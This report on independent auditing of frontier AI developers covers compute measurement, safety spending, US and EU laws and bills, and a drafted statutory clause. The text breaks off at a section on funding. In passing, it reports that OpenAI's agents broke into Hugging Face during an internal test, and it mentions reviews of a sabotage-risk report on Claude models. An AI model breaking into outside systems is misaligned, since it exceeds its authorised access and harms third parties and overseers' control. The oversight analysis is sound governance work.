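# Independent audit bodies for frontier AI: monitoring compute and safety spending

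## What an independent audit body for frontier AI is

An independent audit body for frontier AI is an organisation outside the leading AI companies that checks how much computing power they use, what they use it for and how much they put into safety, and publishes its findings. Without such a body, outsiders lack the records to confirm what a company announces about its computing use and the share that goes to safety. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026 that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one July week had gone to safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic itself had picked the week, decided what counted as safety work and calculated the figure. The company said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier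 labs*, the post that announced these measurements, that it planned to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such numbers.

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Engineers use FLOP to describe how much compute went into training a model, and several laws attach duties to models above a threshold such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour, is more convenient for measuring everything a company does with its chips over a week or a year. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour at full speed. One H100 would need about 28 million hours to do 10²⁶ FLOP, and longer in practice, because chips are idle part of the time while data reaches them.

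An auditor has to distinguish training compute from research compute. Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model. Research compute is all the compute a developer uses to research and build models, including failed experiments but not serving customers. A company can truthfully report a modest figure for training compute while its research compute grows fast.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, though definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of these companies, includes any system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Legislators tend to define the frontier by computation (measured in FLOP) and revenue, which are easier to establish. Few companies qualify under either approach. *AI Chip Users Documentation*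 (2026), from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the industry, covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

Safety spending is the money, staff time and compute that a developer devotes to making its AI safe. Measuring it requires a clear definition of which work counts, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. When work served both purposes equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which lowered its safety figure. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also cautioned that compute alone is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on people than on chips.

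In an audit, someone outside the company uses non-public evidence to check a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency cannot replace audits, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. "Evaluator" is a broader term for any outside organisation that tests models or reviews safety practices, whether or not it works to a formal standard.

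### Four kinds of body

How much an outside body can find out depends mostly on who created it and what it has the right to demand. A government office with legal powers can order a company to hand over documents. For example, the European AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, which can fine a developer that refuses such an order. Not every government body has these powers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release with the developers' consent.

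Private auditors work for a fee, under a law that either requires companies to hire one or specifies who may do the job. The established example is financial auditing, in which accounting firms audit the books of listed companies while public authorities set the rules and punish negligence. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues want the same division of labour for frontier AI, and he has founded a non-profit, AVERI, to promote the idea. AVERI will not conduct audits itself. Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could move into the business, or start-ups could.

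There are also non-profit monitors, which companies admit by agreement. The best-known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), of Berkeley, California. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments. Developers give it access to their models and free use of them, but it has no right to either. Companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw partway through for any reason and could redact any non-public information about themselves. METR did not always tell readers where a company had redacted something. A newer variant, the embedded evaluator, works inside the company with access close to an employee's. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that the heads of both companies promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. That access would still depend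 on the companies' agreement, and they could narrow it.

Scientific panels work from public evidence and do not demand information from developers. The United Nations General Assembly set up one such panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 to assess existing research. Epoch AI is not a panel, but its work shows how much public evidence can reveal about compute. It estimates how much computing power each of the five developers it covers uses for research and for serving customers. This is harder than estimating how many chips each one owns, since some of them rent most of their capacity from cloud companies. Public evidence can also be used to estimate spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million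 in all of 2023. Only internal records can show which chip-hours went to safety.

An audit of resources therefore needs a body with access to the inside of AI companies, which it can get either by compelling them to let it in or by negotiating with them. Brundage and colleagues would have private firms do the audits under public supervision, because they think governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with new models. That argument seems weaker for auditing resources than for testing models. Adding up chip-hours resembles accountancy, which public inspectors do competently in other fields, although separating safety research from other work requires people who understand the research.

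### Testing models, auditing compliance, auditing resources

Outsiders can examine three things, but they have far more practice with the model itself than with the other two. They test a model by giving it tasks and measuring what it can do or tends to do. METR's *Featured Research* lists fifteen publications on such tests, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Three of them, all on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, were done without any company's involvement, which shows that a test can require little access. Tests by the British and American government institutes have also found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

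A compliance audit checks the company's conduct, rather than the model, against a law or the company's own safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The closest existing examples are reviews of risk reports. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic drafted a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR's reviewers received the draft both with and without its redactions and assessed the company's argument in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues rank a METR review of this kind among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give. METR (2026) later examined a section of another Anthropic report, on the risk that models automate AI research, and issued its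 review in two versions. The second anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text, which gave outside readers some idea of what the company was prepared to claim.

A resource audit checks how many chip-hours a developer used, for what, and how much money, staff time and compute went to safety. It exists mainly as a design. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out four steps: the company logs every job that runs on its chips, sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, and lets a third-party auditor verify them. Sorting the jobs is difficult because, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) concede in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, no definition will track exactly which work ends up making models more capable.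 They note that the simplest rule that companies could not game would count all of a developer's work as capability work, but they reject it, partly because it would leave no compute free for safety. Their own definition errs on the side of counting too much work as capability work.

METR's list of its work includes fifteen model tests and several reviews of risk reports, but no audit of a compute total or a safety budget. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the whole field as of December 2025 and found that assessors concentrated on technical systems, often on models alone, and seldom looked at how companies organise their safety work. Their paper includes compute allocation among the records an auditor should see and uses a training compute figure as its example of a claim to verify, but practice lags behind these proposals.

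### The case for auditing resources, and the objections

One reason to monitor compute is timing. A company must obtain chips and assign them to a project before there is a model to test, so a large shift towards a new training run would appear in its records while there was still time to ask about it. Anthropic has made a related point, calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That claim only compares compute with other inputs, though, and Dean and Larsen, who favour compute audits, think their own basic four-step method would not hold up against a company determined to get round it. They propose further safeguards.

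The other reason is that developers make promises about resources. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. To check the pledge, an auditor would need OpenAI's records of how much compute it had secured at that date and how many chip-hours the project received. Testing OpenAI's models would not reveal either figure.

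Critics reply that inputs are weak proxies for risk. Hooker (2024) questions whether there is any amount of compute at which a model's risk profile changes. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives part of the explanation. Training methods differ in how much capability they yield per unit of compute, so two models trained with the same total can differ widely in what they can do. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability for much the same reason. This is a sound objection to inferring danger from a FLOP count, but a weaker one to an audit that reports where a company puts its resources and whether it keeps its commitments, since neither finding depends on compute predicting harm. Still, a body that monitored only training compute would have missed a large change in 2026. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice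 as fast as a year earlier, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Resource audits therefore need to cover research compute as well, and to be accompanied by model tests.

Companies worry more that disclosure helps rivals. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions to METR's November report by saying that an account of what was speeding up the company's research would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to do the same. That is a fair reason to withhold methods, but shares of compute reveal much less, and Anthropic published some of its own without apparent harm. An auditor can read the sensitive records and publish only the totals, as financial auditors do. The public then has to trust the auditor's judgement, so the auditor's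 independence matters even more.

Compliance costs may also favour large firms, because much of an audit's cost does not depend on the company's size. The usual remedy is to exempt companies below a threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This exempts start-ups but leaves a smaller disadvantage for firms just above the threshold. A hypothetical $10 million audit would equal 1% of a $1 billion research budget, but only 0.025% of the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026.

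### Chronology

Outside checking of frontier developers began with tests of models and reached their resources only in the autumn of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | METR's list of evaluations opens with GPT-4 and Claude. |
| July 2023 | Seven US companies promise the White House that independent experts will take part in testing their models before release. OpenAI makes its 20% pledge. |
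| November 2023 | The UK founds its AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the team it had formed to carry out the 20% pledge. |
| August 2025 | The UN General Assembly sets up its scientific panel on AI. |
| October 2025 | METR reviews Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. |
| January 2026 | Brundage and colleagues publish their auditing proposal. AVERI launches with $7.5 million of the $13 million it seeks, Kahn reports. |
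| May 2026 | METR publishes its Frontier Risk Report. |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. OpenAI invites METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate; they receive limited data and call their review brief, WYSO reports. |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commits the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman follows. |
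| 17 September 2026 | Anthropic publishes measurements of its compute allocation. |
| 5 November 2026 | METR reports on the pace of development inside Anthropic, with redactions. |
| 17 November 2026 | Dean and Larsen publish their design for a compute audit, and Westover and Sheffield their definition of capability work. |

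## Writing the legal mandate

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires an outside body to audit a developer's research compute or safety spending. Legislators have focused on safety frameworks, and the auditors they have created or proposed mostly check whether a company follows its own framework. A drafter can still borrow much of a resource auditor's mandate from existing laws and bills, whose thresholds, access rights, deadlines and fines would work for auditing chip-hours as well as risk assessments.

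### The laws and bills as of December 2026

Illinois has the first American law that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the yearly audit a significant step beyond the earlier laws of California and New York. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with its published safety framework. LegiScan's summary of the Act, in *IL SB0315* (2026), lists what a framework must address. The list includes risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models, but not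 compute totals or safety budgets.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create two levels of audits in the United States. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check compliance with its framework. The very largest developers would also hire a licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough.

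The proposal is still only a bill, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It was referred to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By early December, no report of a hearing or a vote had appeared. Trahan was by then reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She released an outline on 19 November, but a week later Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that she had not released new text.

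Bills that the present Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those numbers are short of the 60 senators usually needed to end debate and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. President Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

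The rewriting also matters for Illinois. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new third-party auditing obligations on AI developers, and Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. Her November outline would override only weaker state laws. At a debate covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), the head of a technology trade association warned that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most, while a privacy advocate wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. The November version is better for resource audits because states could require them even if the federal law did not.

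The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand information and evaluate models itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to risks. The Act does not require developers to hire an auditor.

The White House accord of September 2026 creates no legal duties. AP reports that Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors.

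| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Takes effect January 2027; audits from January 2028 | House bill, under revision | In force; fines since August 2026 | Voluntary |
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue over $500 million | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus revenue and spending tests | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Companies that signed |
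| Who checks | Auditor hired by the developer | Auditor hired by the developer; also a licensed assessor for the largest | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Internal and external auditors |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly audit; assessment at least every six months | When the Commission decides | No legal schedule |
| Highest ordinary fine | Reportedly $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
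| Requires an audit of compute? | No | No | No, but the Commission can demand training compute figures | No |
| Requires an audit of safety spending? | No | No | No | No |
| Requires an audit against the developer's own framework? | Yes | Yes; assessors also judge whether it is adequate | No; the Commission checks compliance with the Act | No |

### Who is covered

A threshold for training compute is easy to apply because developers plan the size of a training run before they start it. Under the EU Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The American laws set the threshold ten times higher. Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives'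 *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

A threshold that applies to single models can still miss a large research programme. A company could run ten experiments of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, five times the American threshold in total, without any one of them crossing it. Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given capability because of efficiency gains. The EU Act allows the Commission to raise or lower its threshold as the technology changes. The federal bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them, which seems a mistake.

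Revenue is easier to establish, since companies already report it to investors and tax authorities. Illinois covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue (MS Law Group, *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, 2026). This test exempts start-ups, including a company that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing, even though such a company may be doing little except frontier research.

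Spending on development is closer to what a resource auditor wants to know. The federal bill defines a large developer as one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, argued in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that tying coverage to research and development investment confines the duties to a handful of companies. But a company must also meet the revenue test, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and had no revenue would escape both levels of audit. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by covering a developer that meets either test.

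A spending test also depends on the accounting that a resource audit is meant to check. The bill counts money spent on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. It does not list the cost of serving customers, although a company may use the same chips for both in a single day. A company close to the $10 billion line could stay below it by classing more of its chip-hours as serving customers. The definition also combines safety evaluations and ordinary training in one total, so a company could pass the test without working out what share of the money went to safety.

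In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the general case for regulating companies instead of models. They argue that many of the dangers come from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it guards its models and uses them internally before release, and that rules triggered by one model's properties are poorly suited to governing this conduct. Compute thresholds also become outdated quickly, particularly now that developers improve models through reinforcement learning and by letting them compute for longer before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies whose total spending on AI research and development passes a threshold, such as $1 billion a year.

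The main objection to a spending test is that it would miss a small company that might build a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by training it on the outputs of a more capable one. The test could also cover large technology groups that spend heavily on AI that is nowhere near the frontier. Both are reasons not to use company size as the only trigger for safety rules. They matter less for resource audits, because a company's research compute and safety spending cannot be assigned to one model. Auditing a small developer's budget would also reveal little about the danger of its model, which is better assessed by testing the model itself.

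A bill's definitions can exclude the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would give the Homeland Security Department power to shut down AI systems. Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model. Research compute is internal by definition, so a mandate to audit compute and safety spending should apply whether or not the company has released anything.

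### What the developer must report

The American texts require developers to report on risk. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), Illinois requires regular summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments covering the internal use of models, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The federal bill has similar deadlines. It would also require a public report with each new frontier model, with details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments. Neither that report nor the yearly registration of large developers has to state how much compute the company used or what it spent, so the government would know that a company had passed the thresholds but not by how much.

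Europe collects more, requiring developers to keep documentation for the AI Office that includes each model's training compute, training time and energy consumption. This would let an official check the figure for one model, but not the company's research compute. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in 2025, comes closest to a rule on safety spending. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise that their management will oversee the allocation of staff, money and computing resources to the people responsible for managing the gravest risks, but they do not have to state an amount.

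The United States came close to collecting compute figures directly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to within six months. The rule also covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. At full speed such a cluster would do 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. Companies would have had to answer follow-up questions about their training, their safety tests and the security of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

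The Bureau drew its authority from the Defense Production Act and acted on an executive order from President Biden. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had finalized its rule, and the rule never took effect. A reporting duty is safer in a statute, which a president cannot revoke by executive order. The cluster test is worth reviving because it applies to the hardware, however a company divides its research between models.

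Lawmakers could also reach the hardware through data centres. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a House bill, H.R. 9183, that would require every AI data centre above 50 megawatts to report its environmental impact each year. Operators would publish these reports, leaving out confidential commercial information. The bill's purpose is environmental, but electricity records would also help an auditor judge whether a claimed number of chip-hours was plausible. Many developers rent their chips, though, so a facility's total electricity use would not show how much each developer had used.

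### What the body may demand

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would grant the widest right of access. A licensed assessor could demand unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and "all other information reasonably necessary" for its work. The company could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the assessor would have to describe any material limit on access in its report. The yearly compliance auditor would have a similar but weaker right, because the company could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

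These rights alone would not give auditors access to the compute records, because what is "reasonably necessary" depends on the auditor's task. An auditor checking compliance with a safety framework has only a weak claim to the chip logs unless the framework contains a promise about compute. A developer that expected a resource audit could leave such promises out. The licensed assessors would have a better claim, since they must judge governance and the handling of risk, which would be hard without knowing how many people and chips the safety teams had. The Under Secretary could strengthen that claim by regulation, as the bill lets that official set minimum requirements for assessments. It would be simpler for the statute to name compute and safety spending as subjects of the audit.

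The bill is also unclear about what the government would see. One provision gives the Under Secretary access to the yearly compliance audit in redacted form, but another requires a developer that redacts a published report to send the Under Secretary the full copy. The bill is clear that the government can read the licensed assessors' unredacted reports and the evidence behind them. A drafter should apply that rule to every audit.

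Under the EU Act, the Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to assess a developer's compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fine for supplying false information. If the answers are insufficient, or the scientific panel has warned of a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can include source code. The panel cannot demand information from a company directly, but it can ask the Commission to do so. These powers are strong but tied to the duties in the Act. The Commission could readily ask how much compute a developer used for training, because that determines which duties apply, but it would struggle to justify a general request for safety budgets.

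When a developer rents chips, the best evidence of its compute use may belong to a cloud company. S. 5616, a 2024 Senate bill that Congress never passed, would have created a federal office to oversee advanced models, certain chips and cloud infrastructure together, according to its table of contents on GovInfo. A resource mandate should extend to affiliates and cloud suppliers, at least for the records needed to confirm what the developer reported.

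American drafters also have to account for constitutional limits on searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to contest an inspection before facing a penalty. A public audit body's powers would be more likely to survive a court challenge if a company could ask a judge to narrow a request before complying, with a short deadline to prevent stalling.

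### How often

Illinois and the federal bill both call for a yearly compliance audit, which suits a safety framework that changes slowly. Compute use changes faster, and a developer can begin and finish a large training run between two annual audits. Dean and Larsen propose publishing compute shares every two weeks, but verifying each figure that often would be expensive.

Quarterly reports and a full annual audit seem a reasonable compromise. The 2024 rule would have required quarterly reporting, and the federal bill would require summaries of the risks from internal use every three months unless the government agreed to another timetable. Listed companies, which have included Anthropic since November 2026, already close their books each quarter. An auditor can check part of each quarterly report and leave the rest for the annual audit.

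The body also needs a way to act between scheduled audits. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check that a company had carried out recommended changes or respond to an incident. The assessor would have to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. In resource audits, a sudden change in compute use could trigger an extra assessment, for example if research compute doubled within a quarter or the share used for safety fell by half.

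### Refusals and bad findings

A fine for withholding records has to cost the developer more than the secrecy is worth. In Illinois the attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*. Anthropic spends roughly $40 billion a year on compute, so $3 million is about 40 minutes of that spending. The federal bill's fine of $1 million a day would total $365 million over a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annual compute spending. The European fine, at 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion for a developer with worldwide sales of $50 billion. It applies to incomplete or misleading answers, refusing access for an evaluation, and breaches of the Act's other duties.

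The consequences of a bad finding depend on what the law requires of the company. The federal bill would require developers to comply with their own frameworks, so an auditor who found a serious departure would usually have found a violation that carries a fine. This would give companies a reason to promise little. To counter this, the bill would let licensed assessors find a framework inadequate even if the company fully complies with it. The developer would then have fourteen days to say what it will do, and the assessor would have seven more days to say whether that is enough. The section on assessors sets no fine for the inadequacy itself, although the Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory.

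An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would also have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the section, the Secretary could then use an emergency power to suspend work on the model, and breaking the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The EU Act also lets the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

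No comparable penalty exists for companies found to spend little on safety, and a new audit body should probably not start with one. A legal minimum for the safety share would encourage companies to relabel ordinary research as safety work, and there is not yet a settled definition that would prevent this. The body should be able to punish false figures and refusals from the beginning. Legislators can consider whether to penalize low but honest figures once they have several years of comparable returns.

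Under the federal bill, someone harmed by a model that a licensed assessor had reviewed could sue the assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This protection may persuade firms to enter a new and risky business, but it removes a pressure that helps keep financial auditors careful, the risk of being sued. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence and on a yearly review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would examine the market for assessors and their independence from the industry.

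### Proposals that go further

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei published five principles for federal legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), developers would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve its successors. The government could block training or deployment if capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that met every requirement could still face lawsuits for harm.

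None of the five principles, as InfoCom describes them, requires a developer to report its compute or safety spending, but some could not work without those records. To enforce a waiting period, someone has to know which model ran which research job and when, which the computing cluster's logs would show. Anthropic said it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and had postponed training its next flagship model until January, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026) also reported. An auditor could confirm both claims from staffing records and chip logs.

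Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in the conservative *National Review* that the proposals had met a chilly response outside Anthropic. From the left, Democratic congressman Greg Casar argued that slowing down was not enough and used social media to call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Enforcing a ban would require compute records at least as much as enforcing a slowdown would, because inspectors would have to look for companies' hidden training runs.

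Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act may come closest to a resource audit. Under the new version, according to Lau and colleagues, developers would also face disclosure rules and audits covering recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. To judge how far a company had automated its research, an auditor would have to see how many chip-hours its AI agents used and for which tasks. A drafter could require the same auditor to total the chip-hours used for safety work at little extra cost.

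Other bills would have the government test models itself. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the National Security Agency access to covered models and to information about their training before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The bill would allow 30 days for a review, with one possible extension, and would let the company deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight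 into frontier AI*. Both bills would use information about training to test models, and neither would produce a regular account of how a company uses its chips.

Industry has resisted even the more modest plans. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The auditing non-profit AVERI preferred the later bill. Its policy director, Nat Purser, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though she still wanted improvements. Adding compute and budgets to the audit would probably revive the argument about confidentiality, so the clause should limit who can see the underlying records.

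### A model clause

The draft below gives a public audit body power over compute and safety-spending records. It assumes the statute has already created the body, provided for its funding (perhaps through a levy), and set conflict-of-interest rules.

| Draft text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| **1. Coverage.** This section applies to a company that, together with its affiliates, spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months, or trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. | The FRONTIER Act's spending and compute tests, without its revenue test. The choice of "or" follows Anthropic's proposal. |
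| **2. Quarterly return.** Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the company shall report to the body its total compute, its research compute, the training compute of each model above 10²⁵ operations, and its safety spending in money, staff time and compute. The body shall publish the definitions. | Quarterly timing from the US rule proposed in 2024; training compute from the EU AI Act. The duties to report research compute and safety spending are new. |
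| **3. Records.** The body may require the company, its affiliates and its cloud suppliers to produce the records it needs to check a return, including job logs, chip inventories, invoices, budgets and staffing records. Each request shall state its purpose and deadline. | Access to records from the FRONTIER Act; form of the request from the EU AI Act; cloud suppliers from the subject matter of S. 5616. The list of records is new. |
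| **4. Protection of secrets.** The company may set reasonable security rules for handling the records, but may not use them to withhold a record. The body shall report any material limit on its access. | The FRONTIER Act's rules for licensed assessors, with an express ban on withholding. |
| **5. Challenge.** The company may ask a court to narrow a request within ten days of receiving it. The court shall give the case priority. | *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*; the time limit is new. |
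| **6. Audit.** The body shall audit the returns each year, and may order a further audit after a safety incident or a large change in the use of compute. | Yearly audits from Illinois SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act; extra audits from the FRONTIER Act, with compute use added as a trigger. |
| **7. Penalties.** A company that refuses a valid request, or knowingly reports a false figure, is liable to a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and up to $1 million for each further day of refusal. | Turnover fine from the EU AI Act; daily fine from the FRONTIER Act. |

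Paragraph 2 is the part legislators have not tried and companies would contest most. It leaves the definitions to the body because a statutory definition of safety work written in 2027 might be out of date by 2029. This gives the body considerable power, since every company would look good under a broad definition and bad under a narrow one. A legislature uneasy about this could require the body to consult publicly before changing a definition, and to publish figures under the old and new definitions side by side for a year.

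A state could adopt most of the clause, but paragraph 3 would be hard to enforce against a cloud supplier with no business in the state, and Congress might override all of it. The companies that signed the White House accord could also agree to paragraphs 2, 3, 4 and 6 voluntarily, by contract with an auditor. They would then pay damages for a false return instead of the fine.

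## Paying for the body

Whoever can cut an auditor's income can pressure it over its findings. An audit body can get its money from the audited company, a levy on all developers, general taxation, donors, or users of its reports, such as insurers. Audit bodies often combine these sources. METR relies mainly on donations, including some from the UK's AI Security Institute, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

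### Five sources of money

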